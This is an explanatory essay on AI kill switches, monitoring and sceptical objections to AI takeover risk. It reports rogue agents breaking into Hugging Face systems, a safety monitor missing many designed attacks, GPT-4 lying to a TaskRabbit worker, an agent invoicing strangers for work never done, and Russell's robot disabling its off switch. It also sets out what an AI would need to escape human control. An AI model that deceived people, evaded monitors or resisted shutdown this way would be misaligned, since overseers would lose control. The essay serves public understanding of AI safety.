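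The fines may also be too small to deter the largest companies. The maximum is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned $10 billion a year from a model would make about $27 million a day, so it could pay the higher fine and still have about $7 million a day left. The government could also go to court, which might be the more serious threat.

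In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the year's session ended. In September the Senate had blocked a similar proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). The article also quotes Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who favours mandatory monitoring and thinks the talk of kill switches shows how "nontechnical" people are. Gates said there aren't yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". Agents had taken over some of Hugging Face's computers, but Gates was right that people could still shut the agents down.

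Some people inside the industry also want switches. In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, called for a way for developers and governments to slow or pause AI together, Quartz reported. Clark told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake, according to The Journal. In September he suggested making kill switches mandatory. Anthropic acknowledged that an agreement to pause would be harder to enforce than a nuclear arms treaty, because a company can hide a training run more easily than a country can hide a missile silo.

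The British government rejected calls for a kill switch that same month. Its reasoning, as quoted in the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, was that superintelligences built in the United States would steamroll Britain anyway. This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to prevent a global catastrophe, but a weaker one against having a switch for smaller emergencies. A London think tank's report, described in TIME, recommended that ministers be able to restrict public access to AI models during a crisis such as an attack on infrastructure. That power could limit damage in Britain even if the model kept running elsewhere.

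Some governments already have part of what the campaigners want. Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*, pointed out that California's governor had vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024, but overstated the case in saying that no government could legally halt a leading AI system already in use. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to seek the restriction or withdrawal of a general-purpose model from the EU market, and Italy's data protection authority got ChatGPT switched off within Italy in 2023. China's national emergency plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics since February 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). These powers apply only within each government's own borders, and the Council on Foreign Relations'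 *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* found no concrete international agreement that would extend them.

### Two designs for a switch

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the emergency pause the company built after the Hugging Face attack. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

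In OpenAI's account, people carry out this pause, although Fortune (2026) called it automatic, and fully automatic shutdown in severe cases is still a goal. In the version for customers who use its Astra model, software does stop suspicious activity by itself. The rule for staff sensibly defaults to a pause when there is uncertainty, and people who want to continue have to show that it is safe. Even so, an agent might have about an hour to act. That delay would have been short enough in July, when the monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it might be too long for a faster attack.

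The bigger weakness is that nobody will press the switch unless something alerts them. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI, and it tested one of its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only 8 every time. The attacks were specially designed for the test, so these figures don't show how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour. They still matter, because the switch is meant for systems that try to evade their overseers.

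Monitoring is also expensive, and OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the models it monitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that false alarms will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent runs for a long time. If this happens often, customers will press the company to make the monitor less sensitive.

The other design puts the switch in the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that need an operating licence, which is a digitally signed message valid for a limited time. A protected part of the chip checks the signature and expiry date, and the chip stops working if no new licence arrives. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could require a message from the authorities every minute.

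People can stop a rogue AI running on licensed chips by letting the licences expire. They don't need to find it or send it a command. This would work even on downloaded weights, provided they were running on such chips.

With a one-minute licence, a rogue system could run for at most another minute, but a fault in the licensing service that lasted any longer would also stop every hospital and bank that depended on the chips. With a one-month licence, the chips would keep working through almost any fault, but a rogue system could run for up to a month. Different chips could have different licences, but somebody would have to decide which uses were dangerous.

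Such chips would not help against AI running on other hardware, including the millions of chips already sold. The think tank said that versions of the technology exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in all cutting-edge chips. Anyone who stole the key used to sign licences could keep a rogue system running. Hardware licences therefore look promising for controlling the largest data centres in ten years' time, but much less useful in an emergency soon.

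### What it costs to switch off

People may not want to switch an AI off even when they can. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. In February 2026, OpenAI said that only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it retired the model from ChatGPT despite renewed protests from some of them.

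OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because users objected, and not, as far as anyone knows, because the model had tried to avoid being retired. The reversal shows that a company may give in to a small group of upset customers over a model that already has a replacement. A model that millions of people relied on at work would have more defenders. The reversal doesn't show that OpenAI would have kept a dangerous model running, since it had withdrawn GPT-4o to simplify its product.

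Italy provides a rare measurement of what happens when a whole country loses an AI service. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks in April 2023, after an order from the data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting around the block rose, so some of the recovery may have come from people who evaded it.

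Firms rely on AI far more now than they did in 2023, and an outage can cut them off from it without warning. ChatGPT failed for many users for more than ten hours in June 2025, which was inconvenient but not disastrous. Giella reports that in November 2026 a series of technical failures disrupted email, air travel and banking, and affected Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration. These were general computing failures, so they are poor evidence of dependence on AI, but they suggest what could happen if banks and airlines built AI into the same systems and someone then had to switch it off.

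A badly designed switch could itself be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) took this view of the House bill. An attacker who gained control of a national switch could use it to disable every service that ran on the models. To limit disruption, the bill would have officials weigh the risk to critical infrastructure, and it suggests slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version is often the most realistic option because customers keep most of what they were using.

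Open weights protect users from a needless shutdown. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it even if a company cuts off access by mistake or a government orders a shutdown. For the same reason, downloaded models are hard to stop in an emergency.

### When companies did stop

Companies have repeatedly stopped AI systems, sometimes within hours. Vermeer was more pessimistic than this record suggests, telling Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even if a company had one and it was easy to build, because stopping would disrupt the company's operations and put it at a competitive disadvantage.

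| Date | What the company stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because it was posting racist messages | Tay stayed offline, apart from a brief accidental return |
| November 2022 | Meta removed the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism | People could still download the weights |
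| February 2024 | Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones | The feature began to return about six months later |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much | Users went back to the previous version |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI halted tests, isolated a model and paused some training | The largest paused training run restarted on 28 August |

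In the first four cases, the public could see the faults, and stopping cost the company little. Bad publicity gave it a reason to act fast. A company would have much less incentive to stop if the fault were hard to see and the product were earning billions.

OpenAI's response in 2026 is the best evidence that a company will accept a real setback to its work. It quarantined the weights of the model that had driven the Hugging Face attack. It also paused research use of its leading models wherever they could run code or reach the internet, then gradually restored this work under stricter controls. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

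OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, which had not been involved in the attack, because the model might have crossed a threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. This supports Kahana's point about deciding in advance, because the policy gave OpenAI a reason to slow down before Astra had hurt anyone.

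The pause was also limited. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customers' products continued, so OpenAI did not have to take anything away from its users. Its main competitor, Anthropic, did not join in. It said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that stops alone risks falling behind, which is why Clark and Favaro had asked for a way to stop together.

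Some experts thought OpenAI had acted too late. They told Fortune (2026) in July that the models behind the attack might already have reached the level at which company policy required a pause in their development. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signs. In early July its staff could stop the tests at any time, and they restarted them because they did not understand what the agents had been doing.

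## "It has no body"

The objection is that an AI that got past the off switch would still be software, unable to lift a box, turn a valve or fire a gun. Most people have no experience of computers that suggests a program could hurt them physically, so many stop worrying at this point. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, answers several sceptics of this kind, including Shermer and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A reader objected that Aaronson had asked only how the next model or two would kill everyone, which is a narrower and fair question.

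The objection combines two independent claims. One is that software can't do much in the physical world. The other is that a program without a body will never be truly intelligent, and so won't become dangerous.

### Does intelligence need a body?

In a 1948 report, Turing considered building a machine with cameras and motorised limbs that could roam the countryside and learn for itself. He thought this would be too slow and impractical, and proposed starting with a brain "more or less without a body" that would work on games, mathematics, codes and languages. He doubted that it could learn languages, because doing so seemed to depend too much on the senses and on moving around.

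Brooks, the roboticist who expected a superhuman program to understand the trouble it was causing, made perhaps the best-known argument that intelligence needs a body. In papers from 1990 and 1991, he argued that AI researchers had been working on the easy part of intelligence. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could see and move, and comparatively little time to add reasoning, so he thought reasoning was probably fairly simple once the rest was in place. He also argued that a program that only handles symbols has nothing to connect them to the world. Brooks built insect-like robots that could walk over rough ground without a map, because their legs reacted directly to whatever they met.

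Language models are strong evidence against the general claim. They learned languages mostly from text, which Turing had doubted was possible, and agents built on them can do software tasks that take a person many hours. A defender of Brooks might reply that the models depend on the understanding of people with bodies, who wrote the text. That may well be true, but the models can still plan a journey or write a convincing letter. Brooks's argument has held up much better for physical skills.

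### Persuading people

A program without a body can ask people to do physical tasks for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people who persuade others for sport or for a living. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

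The human side included 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and started arriving within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at spotting false ones.

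In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers, from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for it, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Hackenburg and colleagues could detect no effect on a new donation after four and a half months. Fading matters a great deal in politics but much less for a one-off favour such as opening a door, because regretting it the next day doesn't undo it.

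Participants in these experiments had agreed to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more natural situation. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version was instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Opinion moved 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was within the margin of error. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 21 points.

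The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site to create more openings, yet 40% of the chatbot's users never saw a mention. This explains only part of why it had a smaller effect than one open conversation. A passing remark is also much weaker than a proper argument. On the main scale that Velez and colleagues used, the covert version had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. If all of that came from the 60% who did see a mention, the effect on them was about 0.057, which is still less than a sixth of the 0.36 from one open conversation.

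Together, the experiments suggest that AI is very good at persuading someone who is willing to listen, and bad at changing the minds of a whole population without anyone noticing. The second result is reassuring about elections, but it gives less support to the objection, because a machine that needed physical help would need only a few people and could talk to them openly about a job. However, neither team asked anyone to do something dangerous or illegal, which is very different from persuading a stranger to give away 21 pence of an unexpected bonus.

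### Hiring people

An AI can also pay people to act for it, which is simpler than changing their minds. The most famous example comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023. In a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. It asked the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

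A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for GPT-4, which could not browse. The excuse seems to have been the model's own. People often retell this as if GPT-4 had come up with the plan and carried it out alone. They also usually leave out OpenAI's conclusion that in early tests GPT-4 had been ineffective at gaining resources and copying itself without help.

By 2026 agents needed much less help. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes Andon Market, a shop that the start-up Andon Labs opened in April and had an agent called Luna run. The founders signed a lease, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card. Luna found painters and contractors, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff at $22 to $24 an hour, and it now manages them through a messaging app. It pays people to stock the shelves, unlock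 the door and deter thieves because it cannot do these things itself.

A second agent, Mona, runs a café for Andon Labs in Stockholm. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and advertised for staff on LinkedIn. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the café's lead agent read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, and that the café later passed a Swedish labour inspection.

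Purpose-built websites such as RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, also let AI agents search for people and book them for errands. A *Wired* reporter who signed up soon afterwards found mostly jobs promoting AI start-ups, so the site's existence is better evidence of how easy such a service is to build than of demand from AI agents.

Luna's workers know that their manager is an AI, and at least one of them took the job despite disliking what the technology industry had done to San Francisco. An AI offering ordinary-looking work may therefore not need to deceive anyone. Each worker also sees only a small part of a plan, and someone who collects a parcel or rents a storage unit usually doesn't ask what it is for.

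However, these agents still depend on people. Lichtenberg notes that Luna's staff are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Pandey (2026) reported in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that when Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people reviewed the decision and carried it out. An agent acting without its developer's permission would have no company to sign contracts or open a bank account for it. It could use a false identity, but would have to get past checks designed to stop human fraudsters.

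### Earning money

An agent needs an income to keep paying people. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude could earn one, starting with a small fridge in its San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and emailed Andon Labs when the fridge needed restocking. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and lost money overall. Anthropic reported that Claude once promised to deliver orders in person while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it couldn't wear clothes, it tried to send a series of emails to the company's security staff.

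Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks became rare. The AI agent still had to check with a person before buying anything, and people still delivered the goods. It was also still naive enough that, when someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

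Larger businesses have done worse. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It also scheduled staff so badly that the shop closed for three days, and it had lost $13,000 within weeks of opening. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona's café took in $5,700 in roughly its first month and spent more than $16,000, some of it on canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

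Other tests left out the physical shop, but the results were no better. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had never done, and the experimenters cancelled the invoices.

Andon Labs ran a stricter competition from 30 November 2026, with rules against unsolicited messages. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 businesses lost money, for a total of $2,742 before the cost of running the models. They made 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent very little. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists ventures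 such as a same-day funeral programme business, which made two sales and lost $503.

Results were much better in the same company's simulated test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where GPT-6 Astra ran an imaginary vending machine for a year and finished with more than $15,000 on average. Real customers are probably harder to please than simulated ones, but the comparison is not quite fair, since 77 hours is hardly enough time for any new business to find customers.

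These failures support the sceptics for now. An agent that had to pay its staff from its earnings could not employ anyone for long. But an agent can also get money in other ways. Luna hired its staff with $100,000 from Andon Labs and kept them on while losing that money. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained passwords and private data, and an agent with those skills might be able to steal money as well.

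### Controlling machines

Software already operates a great deal of machinery, so an AI may not need a robot of its own. Stuxnet's damage to Iran's centrifuges shows that code can do physical harm. Driverless taxis carry passengers through San Francisco and other cities. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that, once an operator has chosen a target, can steer themselves over the last stretch after jamming has cut the radio link.

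The systems that steer cars and drones are specialised, and a language model can't use them unless someone connects it to them or it hacks in. Even then, it would control only machines that do one thing; a car, for example, can't repair a power line. Whether AI can do the wide range of physical jobs that people do is a harder question.

Robots are furthest along at repetitive jobs in a fixed place. Figure, an American robot maker, reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The target was to place over 99% of them correctly. The robots did only this task, at a station prepared for them, and the numbers come from Figure, which has a commercial interest in reporting good results.

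Success rates fall sharply in less orderly places. In October 2025 Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, in which language models steered a robot vacuum cleaner around an office to find and deliver butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, while people controlling the same robot completed 95%. The robot had no arms, so the tasks didn't test dexterity. The models failed at finding their way and understanding what people wanted. Newer models would probably score higher.

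Brooks thinks dexterity will take much longer than investors expect. In an essay from September 2025, he argued that companies were trying to teach humanoid robots to use their hands mainly from video, which records nothing about touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch alone. Brooks has founded several robot companies and has often been right that forecasts were too optimistic. But his earlier arguments gave no reason to expect language models to work as well as they do. Companies could also add better touch sensors.

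### Choosing military targets

Some of the most lethal effects of AI so far have not required a robot. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to pick out objects in drone footage. The software company Palantir now supplies a version that combines satellite images with other intelligence and suggests targets to officers. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February.

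One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed out-of-date intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

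A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers were presumably working in parallel, so each may have had far longer per target, but the pace still gives people a strong reason to trust what is on the screen. Nobody has suggested that the AI in Maven was pursuing its own aims. The case is relevant because people with weapons were acting on a program's output. If that output is wrong, whether through a mistake or because a misaligned system made it so, people can die even though a human approved every strike.

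### Who would keep the power on?

The simple version of the objection is false because software can have physical effects through people and machines. A stronger version, which still stands, is that nearly everything an AI runs on depends on human labor, so a system that killed or lost its human helpers would soon stop working.

The best-developed analysis comes from RAND. Vermeer, whose doubts about a global off switch came up earlier, led a team that tried to describe how an AI could cause human extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a convincing way, and examined only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Vermeer summarised the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American.

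The team found that even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. The team could not rule out extinction from an engineered disease, but one that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. To kill everyone, an AI would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but mass production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. An AI would somehow have to hide the enormous industrial effort this required.

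Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any one of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it

No current system comes close to meeting the last requirement. In a report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND expected that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

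Some parts would fail much sooner than others. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them by restarting the work, but it could not replace a broken part. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 interruptions. If each had ruined a different chip and nobody had replaced any, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year and half in a little over seven years. Electricity would be the more urgent problem, because power stations need fuel, crews and spare parts, and a neglected grid could fail within days. Making new chips would be harder still, because the most advanced factories use printing machines with around 100,000 parts each, from suppliers in many countries.

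One reply is that an AI can pay or deceive people into doing this work. Luna and Mona show that paying people is realistic, and RAND's own list includes persuasion. But this only helps an AI while there are people left to hire, so it doesn't answer the strongest form of the objection.

A better reply is that a capable system could wait. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* accepts that automating the economy would be the hard part of replacing humanity, but expects people to do most of it themselves, because robots are profitable and countries without them would fall behind. A reader added that a hostile system would need only some industries, such as mining, transport and computing, and could ignore food and medicine. If this is right, the need for human labor only delays the danger, though the delay could be long or short. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told a business conference in June 2026 that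 AI might be two years from running something like Walmart and five from running health care, as Lichtenberg reported, but he was talking about management, and he has a commercial interest in the idea. Judging by the robots of 2025, machines that could mine, build and repair everything an AI needs look considerably further off.

The stronger version also rules out fewer dangers than it seems to. RAND studied only extinction, and existential risk is broader. A system that took control and kept people working would not have to survive without them. Human rulers have always depended on other people to grow their food and fight their wars, and some held power for decades. That dependence gave their subjects some leverage, since a general strike or a mutiny can bring down a government. People might have similar leverage over an AI, as long as enough of them realised what was happening and acted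 together.

An AI's dependence on people also doesn't prevent a failed attempt. A badly informed system might not predict that it would lose its power supply, and one with a short-term goal might go ahead anyway. RAND thought that a nuclear war started by an AI would be cataclysmic even though some people would survive. Vermeer adds that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* gives chimpanzees as a counterexample, because people have wiped out most of them by clearing forests, poaching and spreading disease, without intending to. The comparison is a fair warning about a world that machines already run, but it is weak while people still run the mines and factories.

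Another reader of the post concluded that people should keep control of the machinery that could do the most harm, which is probably the practical lesson for the next few years. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists access to real-world systems among the things AI would have to get much better at before it could cause such a disaster. Companies and armed forces are giving AI more of that access, mostly for ordinary commercial and military reasons.

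| Route | Main evidence | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Models beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers in open text conversations, but eight weeks of covert argument hardly moved opinion | Someone has to be willing to listen and then to act |
| Hiring | Luna and Mona recruited and managed staff | All the physical work, plus a legal employer and a bank account |
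| Earning money | Anthropic's office shop became mostly profitable, but all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' 2026 test lost money | Starting capital, and often approval of purchases and help with mistakes |
| Robots | Humanoids can load parts in a factory, but the best language model completed 40% of Butter-Bench tasks in 2025, against 95% for people | Building and repairing the robots, and most work that needs skilled hands |
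| Military targeting | Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Officers approve the strikes, and crews arm and maintain the weapons |
| Surviving without people | No system has done this, and RAND expects the infrastructure to shut down | Electricity, repairs and new chips |

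## "It has no desires of its own"

Many sceptics expect that an AI able to hire people and operate machines would never use them against anyone, because a machine has no ambition, greed or fear of death. Eminent people have supported this objection since Bostrom's book appeared in 2014.

The most quoted version of this objection is Pinker's *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He complained that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Despots crave power because of how natural selection shaped human brains, he said, and engineers don't need to copy that craving into AI. He found it telling that people who predict doom never imagine AI developing "along female lines", good at solving problems and uninterested in domination.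 The sceptic Michael Shermer made the same argument in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017).

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador developed the point about evolution in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Animals have a survival instinct because the ones without it left fewer descendants. AI systems never went through that process, so they can be intelligent without an urge to survive. Even in nature, intelligence doesn't always come with a drive to dominate. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance.

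Pinker and Bostrom agree here more than either side usually notices. Pinker separates intelligence from goals, which is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes that a clever machine need not want to rule people, Bostrom concludes that it need not care about them, and both conclusions can be true of the same machine.

In an October 2014 review of Bostrom's book for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle made the stronger claim that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives at all. He argued that a malicious superintelligence would be worth fearing only if its malice were real, which would require consciousness. His case rested on his 1980 Chinese room thought experiment. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages with other Chinese symbols. People outside think they are corresponding with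 a Chinese speaker, but nobody in the room understands a word. Searle thought that a computer running a program likewise understands nothing.

### Feeling a desire and pursuing a goal

"Desire" can mean a feeling, such as hunger, and Searle's argument is about desire in this sense. It can also mean a pattern in behaviour, where a system selects actions that lead to a certain result and selects different ones when something gets in the way.

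A chess program behaves as if it wants to win, though hardly anyone believes it feels any desire to. It lists the legal moves, works out what might follow from each, scores every resulting position, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. If its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another. Its programmers don't choose all its habits. The mathematician Olle Häggström explains in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* that a program can adjust its scoring formula by playing thousands of games against itself. It may then start lining up both rooks on a particular file, although nobody programmed it to.

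Häggström uses the term "z-desire", with the z standing for zombie, for something that affects behaviour as a desire would, whether or not anything feels it. A player can lose to a machine that has only z-desires. Searle had accepted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. If so, it could also duplicate the behaviour of somebody who wanted to kill everyone, and its lack of real malice would not help the victims.

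*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, gave much the same answer. It quoted Russell, who said the main concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", and noted that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether such a system is conscious. Searle's version of the objection therefore fails even if he was right about computers, because the argument for existential risk doesn't depend on machines feeling anything.

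But the chess program also helps the sceptics. No chess engine has tried to stop its owner from closing the laptop, even in a winning position. It can only make legal moves, and its only information is the position on the board. A system can protect itself only if it has information about its own situation and some way to change it. Today's agents have both to a degree, since they can read a message about a shutdown and run commands on the computer they are using. The better form of the objection is that even such an agent will not turn against people unless somebody gives it a reason.

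### The coffee robot

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal would supply the reason. His example was also a chess player, but a robot that could act in the world and think through the consequences. He wrote that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, break into other computers and make copies of itself. Breaking into other computers, for example, would let it search further ahead. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) points out that Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and Bostrom called them instrumental values. Neither writer meant an urge, although "drive" sounds like one.

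LeCun and Russell argued in 2019 about whether an ordinary goal could make a machine dangerous. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange, which began when LeCun posted his article online. Russell replied with a simple mathematical model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off on the way, pressing a button that disables the person beforehand raises its average reward from 0.99 to 1. The robot will press the button however small the chance of being switched off, even though nobody has given it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct, because only fetching the coffee is rewarded.

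LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards. If the designers count harm to a person as a loss of 1,000, a gain of 0.01 is far too small to justify it. Zador pointed out that people would retaliate. If disabling the person created more than a 1% chance of failure, the robot would do better to leave them alone. Both replies are correct, and changing the numbers does change the model's behaviour.

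Russell worried about what designers leave out of a robot's objective. A robot that loses 1,000 points for hurting someone but nothing for locking the door behind it still gains 0.01 points by locking the door. Zador had suggested that an all-powerful robot could shield its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell replied that this was one of the things people were trying to prevent.

LeCun also thought that designers could correct a bad objective once they noticed it. Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his point, since a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, because companies do choose bad objectives and can also replace them, at least when the software does nothing to prevent it.

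Two of LeCun's other points deserve more attention. He argued that a robot that only has to fetch one coffee has no further reason to preserve itself after delivering it. He also thought that a goal adopted as a means would be a much weaker motive than a built-in one. The coffee model can't test the second claim, because in the model a gain of 0.01 has the same effect wherever it comes from. In a trained network, the two kinds of goal might well differ in strength.

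Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer, tried to summarise the dispute by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not satisfied with that for an existential risk. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that everyone had missed the main question, which was how likely it is that seeking power would be the best policy, or that a system would learn to seek it, given the goals designers are likely to use.

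### Would an agent pursue everything that helps?

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom argued that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Several philosophers accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows.

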